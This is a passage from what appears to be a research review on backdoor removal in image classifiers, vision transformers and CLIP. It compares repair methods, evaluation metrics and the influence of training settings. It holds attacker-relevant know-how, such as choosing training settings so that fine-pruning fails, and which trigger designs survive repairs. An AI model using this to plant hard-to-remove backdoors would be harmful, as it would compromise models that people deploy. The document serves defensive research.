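| 40 epochs at 0.01 | 94–95% | 13% | 44% |
| 100 epochs at 0.01 | 90% | 2% | 2% |

Pruning only the last convolutional layer failed on every victim of the first kind, but it left an ASR of 12% on the second kind and 2% on the third.

Xu and colleagues do not name a cause. The lower learning rate alone did not make the backdoor removable, and the backdoors in the last row were also slightly weaker to begin with. But strength cannot be the whole explanation, because the WaNet backdoors became both stronger and easier to remove when their learning rate fell during training.

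A victim trained with large steps may need large steps to repair it. Training at a high learning rate tends to leave the model in a broad region of the loss where small steps change little, while a falling rate lets it settle into a narrow minimum that a moderate step can leave. This would fit the schedule experiment, in which a defender's rate of 0.01 often failed on BadNets victims that had trained at 0.01 to the end, and the victims trained at 0.1, which resisted fine-tuning at 0.01 but not at 0.05. It does not explain why 100 epochs of training left a more removable backdoor than 40. No experiment here measured the shape of the loss around these victims, so this explanation is a guess.

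Veldanda and Garg (2020) had already found, in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, that fine-pruning depends on the victim's training. They reused the sunglasses trigger from the 2018 fine-pruning experiments, where the method had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. By varying the learning rate, batch size, starting weights, image preprocessing and optimiser, they found models with the same trigger on which fine-pruning failed. Clean faces activated the backdoor neurons in these models, so the defender could not find them by looking for neurons that stay inactive on clean images. In their comparison of defences, the sunglasses attack still had an ASR of 96% after fine-pruning.

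Veldanda and Garg did not isolate which training setting was responsible, but their result shows that an attacker can defeat fine-pruning by searching through ordinary training settings, without the decoy channels of the 2018 experiments. The attacker can then hand over the model whose backdoor is hardest to remove. This requires control of training, as in the original BadNets scenario, rather than just the ability to add images to someone else's dataset.

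### Two explanations for the effect of the poisoning rate

Wu and colleagues found in 2022 that poisoning more images can make a backdoor easier to remove. For some attacks, the ASR after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse rose with the poisoning rate up to a point and then dropped sharply.

They attribute the drop to how well the victim model fits clean images. Before the repair, a model trained on 5% poisoned data classified 99% of the tuning images correctly, and one trained on 10% poisoned data classified 92%. The second model makes more mistakes, which produce the large gradients that fine-tuning needs. Fine-tuning also changed the neurons' activations on triggered images much more at 10% poisoning than at 5%. Wu and colleagues gave the same explanation, with the same two figures, when they extended the benchmark in 2024.

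The activation plots that accompany this argument show LC, and the text names no other attack for the accuracy figures. LC is a clean-label attack, so at 10% poisoning the victim never sees an ordinary picture of the target class. If it still recognises 99% of the images in the other nine classes, its accuracy q on the target class follows from

$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\,q=0.92,\qquad q=0.29.$$

On this assumption, the victim model misclassifies about seven in ten ordinary images of the target class, and fine-tuning has to reteach it most of that class. BadNets and Blended leave most of the target class's images unaltered, so the fall from 99% to 92% can't be assumed to apply to them.

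Min and colleagues attribute the same pattern to entanglement, meaning that at low poisoning rates the model's features for triggered images mix with those for target-class images.

If fine-tuning works because the victim fits the tuning images poorly, the defender should succeed at any poisoning rate by tuning on images that the victim gets wrong. Min and colleagues came close to testing this. They tuned on images that the victim had not seen, some of which it got wrong, and at 1% poisoning fine-tuning still failed on BadNets, Blended and LC. This favours the explanation based on features over the one based on poor fit. Training only the last layer also succeeds at high poisoning rates, which is possible only if the features already differ.

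The poisoning rate may be a proxy for the share of target-class images that carry the trigger. In Min and colleagues' results, fine-tuning worked on BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% and above, but on LC it already worked at 5%. A dirty-label attack at 10% adds about 5,000 triggered images to the target class's 5,000 genuine ones, while LC at 5% puts the trigger on 2,500 of the class's 5,000 images. In both cases, about half of the images labelled as the target class carry the trigger, which may make it easier for a model to represent them as a separate group. Min and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and four attacks are too few to establish it.

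### Does BadNets at 10% help the defender?

At 10% poisoning, the usual benchmark rate, BadNets lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points in the BackdoorBench set-up of Xu and colleagues, compared with matching models without a working backdoor. In their other set-up, which used 5% poisoning, the loss was 0.5 points. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, the BadNets-backdoored model also has lower clean accuracy at 10% than the models backdoored with Blended, LF and SSBA.

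BadNets may be easy to remove in these tests partly because its victim models fit clean images less well, and the patch itself may cause that poor fit. Random cropping during training can cut off a small corner patch, which leaves an ordinary image with the wrong label, whereas an overlay remains visible after cropping. If so, the standard comparison between a patch and an overlay is also a comparison between a worse-fitted model and a better-fitted one.

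This remains an inference, and two of the 2026 results count against it. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the BadNets victims by another point, whereas one would expect accuracy to rise if fine-tuning had been correcting useful mistakes. When Xu and colleagues held the victim's learning rate constant, the models became less accurate and the backdoor became harder to remove. The three basic methods raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.8 points in the runs they cleared, so there was plenty to correct, yet they failed in most of the others. However, all these figures are test accuracies. Fine-tuning depends on how well the victim fits the tuning images, and a victim can fit those almost perfectly while making more errors on the test set.

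### Why extent alone fails

WaNet is the clearest example of a trigger that covers the whole image but is still easy to remove. Its warp moves pixels everywhere, yet the three basic methods removed it in 21 of 24 runs with the benchmark's training setting, and in all 33 runs where the victim was trained with a falling learning rate. The 33 runs rule out the explanation that WaNet was easy to remove only because the benchmark's setting left its training unfinished. Those victims had the same kind of schedule, network and poisoning rate as the Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool victims, but the results were at opposite extremes.

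Results for BPP, which reduces the number of colour shades across the whole picture, support the same conclusion. In the re-runs, fine-tuning and NAD each removed the backdoor from at least three of the five BPP models. In Veldanda and Garg's traffic-sign models, the image-wide trigger was easier to remove than the patch. Fine-pruning cut the ASR of a photographic filter, which recolours the entire image, from 90.1% to 45.5%, but left that of a Post-it note trigger at 99.7%.

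WaNet and Blended still behaved differently once their schedules matched, so training cannot explain the whole outcome. The attack itself also makes a large difference, possibly because WaNet teaches the model to ignore warps that differ slightly from the right one. A backdoor that responds only to one precise warp may stop working after a small change to the parameters, while a model that has learned a cartoon overlay may recognise it even after fairly large changes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sha and colleagues tested this, but a researcher could do so by training WaNet without its extra warped images and repeating the repair.

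### An experiment that would separate the causes

A test that enlarges one pattern, such as random noise, from a corner to the whole picture can separate area from strength, but it must also vary the poisoning rate to show what training contributes. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the Euclidean size of the change is roughly

$$\alpha\,g\,\sqrt{3072\,a},$$

where a is the share of the image that the pattern covers, α is the blend ratio and g is the typical gap between the pattern and the image. Area enters through a square root, so a pattern that grows from 1% of the image to all of it must become ten times fainter to keep the same total size. Four triggers would be enough:

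| Trigger | Area covered | Blend ratio | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 1% | 1.0 | 5.5g |
| Faint patch | 1% | 0.2 | 1.1g |
| Very faint overlay | 100% | 0.1 | 5.5g |
| Faint overlay | 100% | 0.2 | 11.1g |

The first two triggers cover the same area and differ only in strength. The first and third have the same total size but very different areas. The second and fourth change each pixel by the same amount but differ in area and total size.

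The experimenters would plant each trigger with wrong labels at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using one training schedule and at least five random seeds per combination. This would produce at least 60 backdoored models, plus matching models without a backdoor. The faint patch might not reach a high ASR at 1%. The experimenters would have to report such failures separately, so that a defense isn't credited with removing a backdoor the model never learned.

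The backdoored models would also have to fit the clean images about equally well, which the existing comparisons do not ensure. Experimenters could measure each model's loss on the tuning images before the repair and compare only models with similar losses, training more models from new seeds if the groups' losses do not overlap. Accuracy is too coarse a measure because two models can both classify 99% of the images correctly and still differ greatly in confidence, which determines the size of the gradients. Stopping some models' training early would be a poor way to match them because it would also change how firmly they learned the trigger.

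Testing the defense at a single learning rate would only show whether that rate was large enough. Raising the rate in stages, starting again from the original victim each time, would be more informative. At each stage, the test would measure the ASR and the accuracy lost by the matching clean model, to find the lowest rate that brings the ASR to 5% and the accuracy lost at that rate. If the solid patch and the very faint overlay needed different rates, extent would matter even at equal total size. If the required rate depended on total size regardless of area, strength would be the better explanation. If all four triggers needed about the same rate once the poisoning rate and the clean fit were equal, most of the reported difference between patches and overlays would come from how researchers trained the victims.

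## Do the results hold for larger images, other architectures and scarce clean data?

Most of the evidence comes from ResNets and images 32 pixels wide, and the wider literature also tends to use small images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for testing, and only about a fifth of the papers included ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

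Abad and colleagues then completed 2,798 runs of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label Narcissus. AdvDoor adds one faint pattern, chosen because it misleads a classifier on many images. They ran each defence, including NAD and I-BAU, with the default settings in its official code.

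### From MNIST to ImageNet-1K

On MNIST, the choice of trigger among BadNets, Blended and WaNet made little difference. NAD left an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 10% to 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. I-BAU sometimes did better on WaNet but lost accuracy. The other two attacks never worked on MNIST, even without a defence.

Abad and colleagues report that NAD's success on CIFAR-100 depended heavily on the attack. NAD cut the attack success rate of "localized/additive" triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%, but Narcissus was much harder to remove. They contrast simple triggers with ones that blend into the meaning of the image. BadNets and Blended both use simple triggers, so the result doesn't show whether patches or overlays are easier to remove.

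NAD's result for Blended is also weaker than it looks, because much of the Blended backdoor was missing before NAD began. Without any defence, Blended reached an average ASR of only 37% to 51% on the three convolutional networks, compared with at least 97% for BadNets.

NAD's average over all attacks on CIFAR-100 was 20.5% at 5% poisoning and 25.0% at 20%. Narcissus can't be part of these averages, because a clean-label attack poisons only images from the target class, which make up 1% of the data with 100 equal classes. That leaves BadNets, Blended, WaNet and AdvDoor. If the four count equally and BadNets and Blended were near zero, WaNet and AdvDoor must have averaged about 40% at 5% poisoning and 50% at 20%. Both change the whole image, so some image-wide triggers probably survived NAD where the patch did not.

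On ImageNet-1K, both NAD and I-BAU made the models useless as classifiers. Undefended networks without a backdoor had clean accuracies between 58% and 82%. Clean accuracy averaged 0.1% after NAD, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and between 1% and 2% after I-BAU. The attack success rates therefore mean very little here. After NAD, attack success was about 50% at most poisoning rates, as would happen if half the models gave the target class for every image and half gave some other class.

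Default settings are a plausible cause of the poor results. Abad and colleagues chose them for fairness and accept that their results probably underestimate several defences. Karim and colleagues' mask-training method kept the success rates of BadNets, Blended and SIG below 4% on ImageNet, so repair is possible on large images. I-BAU's defaults were already a poor fit for CIFAR-100, where they left models that had never had a backdoor with only 39.6% accuracy.

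The number of classes also affects how much of the target class is poisoned at a given poisoning rate. At 1%, a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 adds 500 triggered images to a target class of about 5,000. On CIFAR-100 it adds 500 to a class of about 500, and on ImageNet-1K it adds about 13,000 to a class of 1,300. If backdoors are easier to remove by fine-tuning once half the images labelled as the target carry the trigger, as the results of Min and colleagues hint, then 1% on CIFAR-100 should resemble 10% on CIFAR-10. Backdoors planted at the same poisoning rate in different datasets may therefore not be equally hard to remove, which would make comparisons between them misleading.

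### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers alternate between passing information among tokens and processing each token separately. The model classifies the image using an extra token that gathers information from the whole image. A small patch trigger alters only a few tiles, while an overlay alters all of them.

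Defences designed for convolutional networks lose much of their effect on transformers, according to Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They asked whether a transformer's backdoor can be removed at all by a simple change to the weights, and gave themselves the real trigger to find out. They ran clean and triggered versions of the same images through the model and averaged the difference in activations at one layer. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $\hat r$. They then changed every weight matrix W that writes into the tokens:

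$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W.$$

The new matrix produces the same output as the old one, minus any component along $\hat r$. Over 33 backdoored models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. ASR ended below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. The average for the 13 CIFAR-100 models was 15.9%, which implies that the Blended models kept more than half of their attack success.

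Karayalçin and colleagues suggest why Blended, the best-known overlay attack, might be difficult. Its cartoon looks different in each tile, so the early layers have to detect a different feature at each position and combine the results later. WaNet, SSBA and BPP make small changes that the model can recognise within any single tile, and their signal reaches the classifying token in earlier layers. BadNets and TrojanNN, two patch attacks, behaved like Blended in this respect, so the attacks divide into those that use fixed patterns and those that use subtle, distributed ones.

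These results show that one direction accounts for most of the backdoor in these models, for patch triggers and most image-wide triggers. None of this is a usable defence, because it requires the trigger.

### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network encodes images and another encodes text, and the model classifies an image by finding the class description whose encoding is closest to the image's. An attacker can poison CLIP by pairing triggered images with captions about bananas, for example.

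Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove the backdoor by first making it stronger:

1. Take the backdoored parameters $\theta_b$ and fine-tune them on a small set of triggered images labelled with the attacker's target, which gives $\theta_{b+t}$.
2. Compute the change, $\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b$. This approximates the direction in which the parameters move when the model learns the trigger.
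3. Move the original parameters the other way:

$$\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau.$$

The number α sets how far to move the parameters. The method assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary task occupy separate directions, so that moving along one does not affect the other.

The method left an ASR below 2% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on all three datasets when it was given the real trigger and 2,000 triggered images and repaired only the image encoder. BadNets, the patch trigger, was slightly harder to remove than the other two, which are image-wide. The difference was clearer on a convolutional version of CLIP, where removing BadNets reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 points and left an ASR of 3% to 5%, while removing either image-wide trigger reduced accuracy by 2 to 4 points and left an ASR near zero.

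In a harder test, Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs and trained both encoders. When the defender did not know the trigger, an existing tool, DECREE, reconstructed one by searching for the smallest pattern that makes different images produce similar encodings. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet for two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. CleanCLIP and RoCLIP are earlier defences that train on distorted copies of clean images and captions. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to get the triggered examples wrong.

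| Repair | BadNets, B/32 | Blended, B/32 | WaNet, B/32 | BadNets, L/14 | Blended, L/14 | WaNet, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 99.7% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 clean pairs | 13.7% | 2.0% | <0.1% | 58.0% | 14.3% | 37.7% |
| RoCLIP | 47.9% | 6.4% | <0.1% | 97.6% | 76.7% | 88.8% |
| CleanCLIP | 4.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% | <0.1% |
| Subtraction, trigger known | 0.4% | 0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
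| Subtraction, trigger reconstructed | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent, trigger reconstructed | 8.3% | 76.4% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

All three defences that use only clean pairs left BadNets with the highest ASR on both model sizes. This reverses the usual CIFAR-10 result at 10% poisoning and fits the view that patch triggers are harder to remove.

When the defender knew the trigger, its type made almost no difference. With a reconstructed trigger, the results depended on the removal method, since subtraction worked well against Blended but gradient ascent had little effect on it. Subtraction failed only against the patch on the larger model, at 15.3%. Clean accuracy had fallen by only 0.6 points there, so a larger α might have removed more of the backdoor, but a defender without the real trigger would have had no reason to try one. On the smaller model,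 removing Blended with the reconstructed trigger reduced accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 for BadNets.

Reconstruction also limits which attacks the method can handle. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, whose patch the attacker optimises against CLIP. For SIG, the reconstructed pattern made the model answer "television", but it had the same effect on a CLIP model without a backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real target only by comparing the two models' scores, which requires a clean copy of the model. Subtraction then left SIG at 5.4%.

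*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) takes the more familiar approach of adding a reconstructed trigger to correctly labelled tuning images. It applies to prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to a task by learning a short input for the text encoder. The ASR of Blended fell from 99.7% to 7.6% with no loss of clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy on a single dataset can understate how much a repair harms a model that people use for many tasks. In the BadNets repairs, plain fine-tuning lowered the smaller CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.8% to 52.4%, and CleanCLIP lowered it to 48.4%, while subtraction with the known trigger left it unchanged.

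### The same pattern as a patch and as an overlay

The BadNets and Blended triggers in those CLIP experiments were both random noise. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) used regular patterns instead and got very different results. It poisoned 0.5% of the image-text pairs and gave the defender 250,000 clean ones. Its own repair method, PAR, fine-tunes the model on clean pairs while pushing its encodings away from those of the poisoned model, until the average squared distance between the two sets reaches 2.15. For encodings of length 1, that distance corresponds to an angle slightly larger than a right angle.

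The table shows the ASR on ImageNet after each repair, for CLIP with a ResNet-50 and with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. Before repair, the ASR was at least 85%, except for the noise overlay on ViT-B/32, where it was 51%.

| Trigger | CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | PAR, ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
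| Noise overlay | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Overlaid text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

For CleanCLIP, the trigger's pattern often mattered more than the area it covered. On ViT-B/32, changing an overlay from noise to triangles raised the remaining ASR from almost nothing to 91%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the distortions that CleanCLIP applies during training, which resemble noise but not stripes or triangles. When they tested this by adding stripes to the distortions, CleanCLIP removed the striped overlay but still failed on overlaid text. Li and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with weaker evidence.

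The stripes also provide a nearly direct test of extent, since they appear both as a patch and as an overlay. After PAR, the ASR was 42% to 50% for the patch and 0.1% for the overlay, which supports the view that patches are harder to remove. But the patch replaced the pixels completely, while the overlay mixed in the stripes at a strength of only 3%, so strength could explain some or all of the gap.

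### Tuning images from another source

A clean tuning set of 5% of the training data is a generous assumption for a large model. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 pairs, which is only 0.06% of CLIP's original data but a hundred times as many examples as the usual tuning set for CIFAR-10. Computing demands can shrink the set further. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* repairs only a small adapter module and normally tests ANP with 500 clean samples, but it had to use 128 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

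A defender without trusted images from the original source might generate some or collect them elsewhere. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five sources of tuning images: the victim's own training images, reserved images from the same dataset, images with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models and, for CIFAR-10, shrunken ImageNet photographs. All comparisons used 10% poisoning and a 5% tuning set.

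The victim's own training images preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place. Unseen images helped most where training images did badly, as in plain fine-tuning against Blended. This agrees with the argument that fine-tuning needs errors to correct. The choice of images may also explain why FST removed BadNets for Min and colleagues, who used unseen images, but not for Iwahana and colleagues. Wei and colleagues, who used reserved images, found that FST cut BadNets' success rate to below 2%.

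Fine-tuning lost more accuracy when it used images less like the original data. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.7% after plain fine-tuning on reserved images, 86.2% after fine-tuning on synthetic ones and 76.4% after fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs. The ASR stayed below 4% in all three cases. ANP and NPD, which change fewer parameters, lost less accuracy.

Wei and colleagues propose to adjust the images before using them, a step they call Guided Input Calibration. For each tuning image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the defender finds a small change $\epsilon_i$ that makes the victim model f more confident in the correct label:

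$$\min_{\epsilon_i}\;L\bigl(f(x_i+\epsilon_i),\,y_i\bigr)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert_\infty\le 0.1 .$$

The limit applies to each pixel value separately. Any purification method can then use the adjusted images. The next table gives FT-SAM's ASR with and without this step, and its clean accuracy in brackets.

| Victim's dataset and tuning images | Calibrated? | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware |
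|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs | no | 0.8% (79.7%) | 10.1% (80.5%) | 1.6% (85.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs | yes | 1.3% (87.0%) | 10.5% (88.7%) | 1.4% (90.5%) |
| GTSRB, synthetic | no | 0.4% (90.1%) | 0.8% (88.4%) | 0.9% (93.4%) |
| GTSRB, synthetic | yes | 0.4% (96.6%) | 1.4% (92.0%) | 0.4% (96.0%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, synthetic | no | <0.1% (15.4%) | 0.2% (18.6%) | 2.0% (22.0%) |
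| Tiny ImageNet, synthetic | yes | 0.1% (39.6%) | 0.4% (43.1%) | 1.6% (45.0%) |

Calibration recovered much of the lost accuracy and changed the ASR very little. The ASR stayed above 5% only for Blended on CIFAR-10, where it was about twice the level that Zhu and colleagues reached with the same method and ordinary tuning images. On Tiny ImageNet, the uncalibrated repairs were nearly useless because they left the model with 15% accuracy, and even the calibrated repairs fell short of the 51% to 52% that Zhu and colleagues kept. These results agree with those of Karim and colleagues and contradict those of Iwahana and colleagues on whether FT-SAM removes BadNets on GTSRB.

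Synthetic data led to a similar tradeoff for CLIP. When Singh and colleagues gave PAR 500,000 synthetic pairs instead of 250,000 real ones, the striped patch's attack success rate on ViT-B/32 fell from 50.1% to 3.7%, but clean accuracy also fell from 54.4% to 48.0%.

Calibration has two possible drawbacks for backdoor removal. It makes the victim fit the tuning images better, which reduces the gradients that fine-tuning depends on, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the ASR can rise as a result. It also uses a backdoored model to adjust the images. One way to raise that model's confidence on an image of the target class is to add something like the trigger, and training on such images would reinforce the backdoor. The limit of 0.1 rules out a bright patch, which changes pixel values by far more, but not a faint overlay, since a blend at α = 0.2 changes a typical value by only about 0.08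 under the assumptions used earlier. Wei and colleagues found no sign of trigger patterns in the adjusted images, and the ASR of Blended rose by less than a point in every test in the table.

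## Does a low attack success rate show that the backdoor is gone?

An ASR of 1% after a repair means that the trigger has almost stopped working on the test images. It does not show how much the repair damaged the model or whether the method would remove a different trigger. The parameters may also still hold most of what the model learned about this trigger, so that training on a few examples would restore the backdoor.

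### One rating for two results

Many comparisons merge the two usual scores into a defence effectiveness rating. Write ΔA for the fall in ASR and ΔQ for the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. The rating is

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\bigl[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\bigr].$$

A defense scores 1 if it completely removes a backdoor with a 100% ASR and the model loses no accuracy. Four invented cases illustrate intermediate scores.

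| Case | ASR | Clean accuracy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 100% → 5% | 93% → 91% | 0.965 |
| No repair at all | 100% → 100% | 93% → 93% | 0.5 |
| Ruined model | 100% → 10% | 93% → 10% | 0.535 |
| Weak backdoor, fully removed | 50% → 0% | 93% → 93% | 0.75 |

The ruined model picks one of ten classes at random, so it outputs the attacker's target class a tenth of the time and the correct class a tenth of the time. Its attack success rate has fallen by 90 points and its accuracy by 83, so a score that subtracts the second drop from the first ranks it above the original backdoored model.

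An ASR threshold without an accuracy limit can also count a ruined model as a successful removal. Xu and colleagues used an early version of the ANP code that left some models with 10% accuracy, and they recorded these as successes. In later tests, their 20-point limit on accuracy loss excluded 48 RNP runs whose ASR was low only because the defence had destroyed the model.

The last row of the table matters for comparing triggers. In the experiments described earlier, SSBA at 0.5% poisoning had an ASR of only 50% before any defence, so even a perfect repair could score at most about 0.75. A repair that cuts a Blended backdoor's ASR from 100% to 50% gets the same score but leaves the attacker with a working trigger.

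### What an average over triggers hides

Suppose a patch backdoor and an overlay backdoor both start with an ASR of 100%. One method removes the patch backdoor completely and leaves the overlay backdoor untouched, while another halves the ASR of both. Both methods have an average ASR of 50% and an average rating of 0.75, but an attacker who knows that the defender uses the first method can choose the overlay and keep an ASR of 100%.

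*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Amula et al., 2025) contains a real example. Its combined score appears to average the share of the ASR that a defence removes and the share of clean accuracy that it keeps, so doing nothing scores 0.5. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.95 on BadNets, 0.50 on Blended and 0.53 on SIG. The mean is 0.66, which a method could also reach by removing about a third of the ASR for each attack and keeping all of the clean accuracy.

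The choice of attacks can reverse the ranking of two methods. In their 2026 work on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues tested eight attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after repair for four of them, the average over all eight, and the average without Narcissus.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended | SIG | Narcissus | Average of eight | Average without Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
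| Neural Cleanse | 1.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 28.1% | 20.5% |
| I-BAU | 1.5% | 46.4% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| ANP | 0.2% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 97.5% | 15.3% | 3.6% |
| SAU | 2.4% | 8.0% | 35.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

SAU has a lower average attack success rate than ANP across all eight attacks, but a higher one without Narcissus. Neural Cleanse removed BadNets and Blended but had no effect on SIG, so its average of 28% describes none of its results well. The number of triggers removed and the worst result would be more useful to a defender than the average.

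Even the ASR for a single trigger can be unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them.

### Running the defence on a model without a backdoor

Some of the drop in clean accuracy after a defence may occur on any model, backdoored or not, although researchers usually attribute the drop to removing the backdoor. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each backdoored model with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned images, then ran the same defence on both. They call the twin's drop in clean accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

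BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on 50,000 images, ten of them poisoned. A twin counted as clean only if its ASR was below 5%. For Blended, ten poisoned images produced an ASR of 11% to 16%, so Xu and colleagues had to use just one. Twins trained with no poisoned images gave results within 0.35 points of the others.

The table shows how many points of clean accuracy BadNets victims and their twins lost, averaged over 11 seeds. A negative number is a gain.

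| Defence | Lost by the victim | Lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU lower accuracy more in the clean twin than in the backdoored model, so their published accuracy losses understate the loss in an ordinary model. The backdoored models lost less because the backdoor had already lowered their accuracy by about two points.

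This starting gap also means that a simple subtraction can't show how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor. Across these six defences and Neural Cleanse, the victims lost an average of 2.34 points of accuracy and the twins lost 1.98, a difference of 0.36 points (95% interval −0.26 to 0.98). The victims' final accuracy was 2.42 points below their twins', but most of that gap existed before the defence. Xu and colleagues report both figures and don't claim that either is the true loss from removal.

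A defender who does not know whether a model has a backdoor needs both columns of the table. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}}+p\,c_{\text{victim}},$$

where the two costs are the losses of the twin and the victim. At p = 0.1, that comes to 0.2 points for fine-tuning, 2.6 for SAU and 5.5 for I-BAU. ANP's cost is higher than the table suggests, because the benchmark picks its pruning threshold with the help of the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that never looks at the ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

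I-BAU also left models with poor accuracy on CIFAR-100 in tests by Abad and colleagues. Accuracy was nearly the same at all four poisoning rates as with no attack, so the damage had almost nothing to do with backdoors. Most of the 183 papers they reviewed do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and fewer than half report clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a run without a backdoor.

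### Victims with unfinished training

For some attacks, defences appear to improve the model. This is because of the training schedule discussed earlier, in which WaNet's learning rate never falls. Xu and colleagues found the same setting in BPP and Input-aware. Models backdoored by these three attacks start with unusually low accuracy, and a defence that includes fine-tuning on clean images completes their training.

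The schedule swap described earlier shows that the attack is not the cause. The table gives the average change in the twins' accuracy after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Attack | Learning rate during the twin's training | Change in the twin's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | falls (benchmark's setting) | −0.50 points |
| BadNets | stays at 0.01 | +2.08 points |
| WaNet | stays at 0.01 (benchmark's setting) | +1.84 points |
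| WaNet | falls | −0.78 points |

None of these models had a working backdoor, so the gains cannot come from removing one. Fine-tuning and NAD tend to raise a model with low accuracy to a level that depends on the defence. On BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 10% poisoning, accuracies spanned more than 31 points before fine-tuning and less than 3.5 points afterwards. The reported accuracy loss for a low-accuracy model is its starting accuracy minus the level the defence brings it to, which is negative if the model started below that level.

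This is a serious problem for comparisons between patches and image-wide triggers. At the benchmark's settings, the three basic repairs lowered the accuracy of the BadNets victims by about 1.0 point on average and raised that of the WaNet victims by 3.1, a gap of about four points. When the WaNet victims also trained with a falling learning rate, the repairs raised their accuracy by only 0.25 points, and the gap shrank to 1.2. A reader who saw only the four-point gap could conclude that a warp is easy to separate from ordinary features and a patch is not.

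The rating obscures the problem because max(0, ΔQ) counts a gain in accuracy as zero. Fine-tuning a model backdoored with WaNet then appears to do no harm, while the same procedure on a model backdoored with BadNets is penalized. Removing the max would be worse because the rating would then reward the gain. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring lost accuracy relative to a clean model trained with the benchmark's standard recipe, so that every attack has the same baseline.

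The error affects claims that a method improves accuracy, but not rankings of defences within one attack, where every method starts from the same victim. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two base such a claim mainly on these victims. In one of them, models defended with TSBD had an average accuracy of 91.70% over all attacks, compared with 91.34% for the undefended models. In a re-run on WaNet, TSBD raised even the twin's accuracy by 1.1 points, but lowered it by 2.6 points when the twin had been trained with a falling learning rate.

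### Relearning from a handful of triggered images

Accuracy and attack success rate measure a model's current behavior. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (October 2024) retrained repaired models to look for what remained of the backdoor. If a repair has removed the backdoor, the model should need about as many examples to learn the trigger as a model that never had the backdoor.

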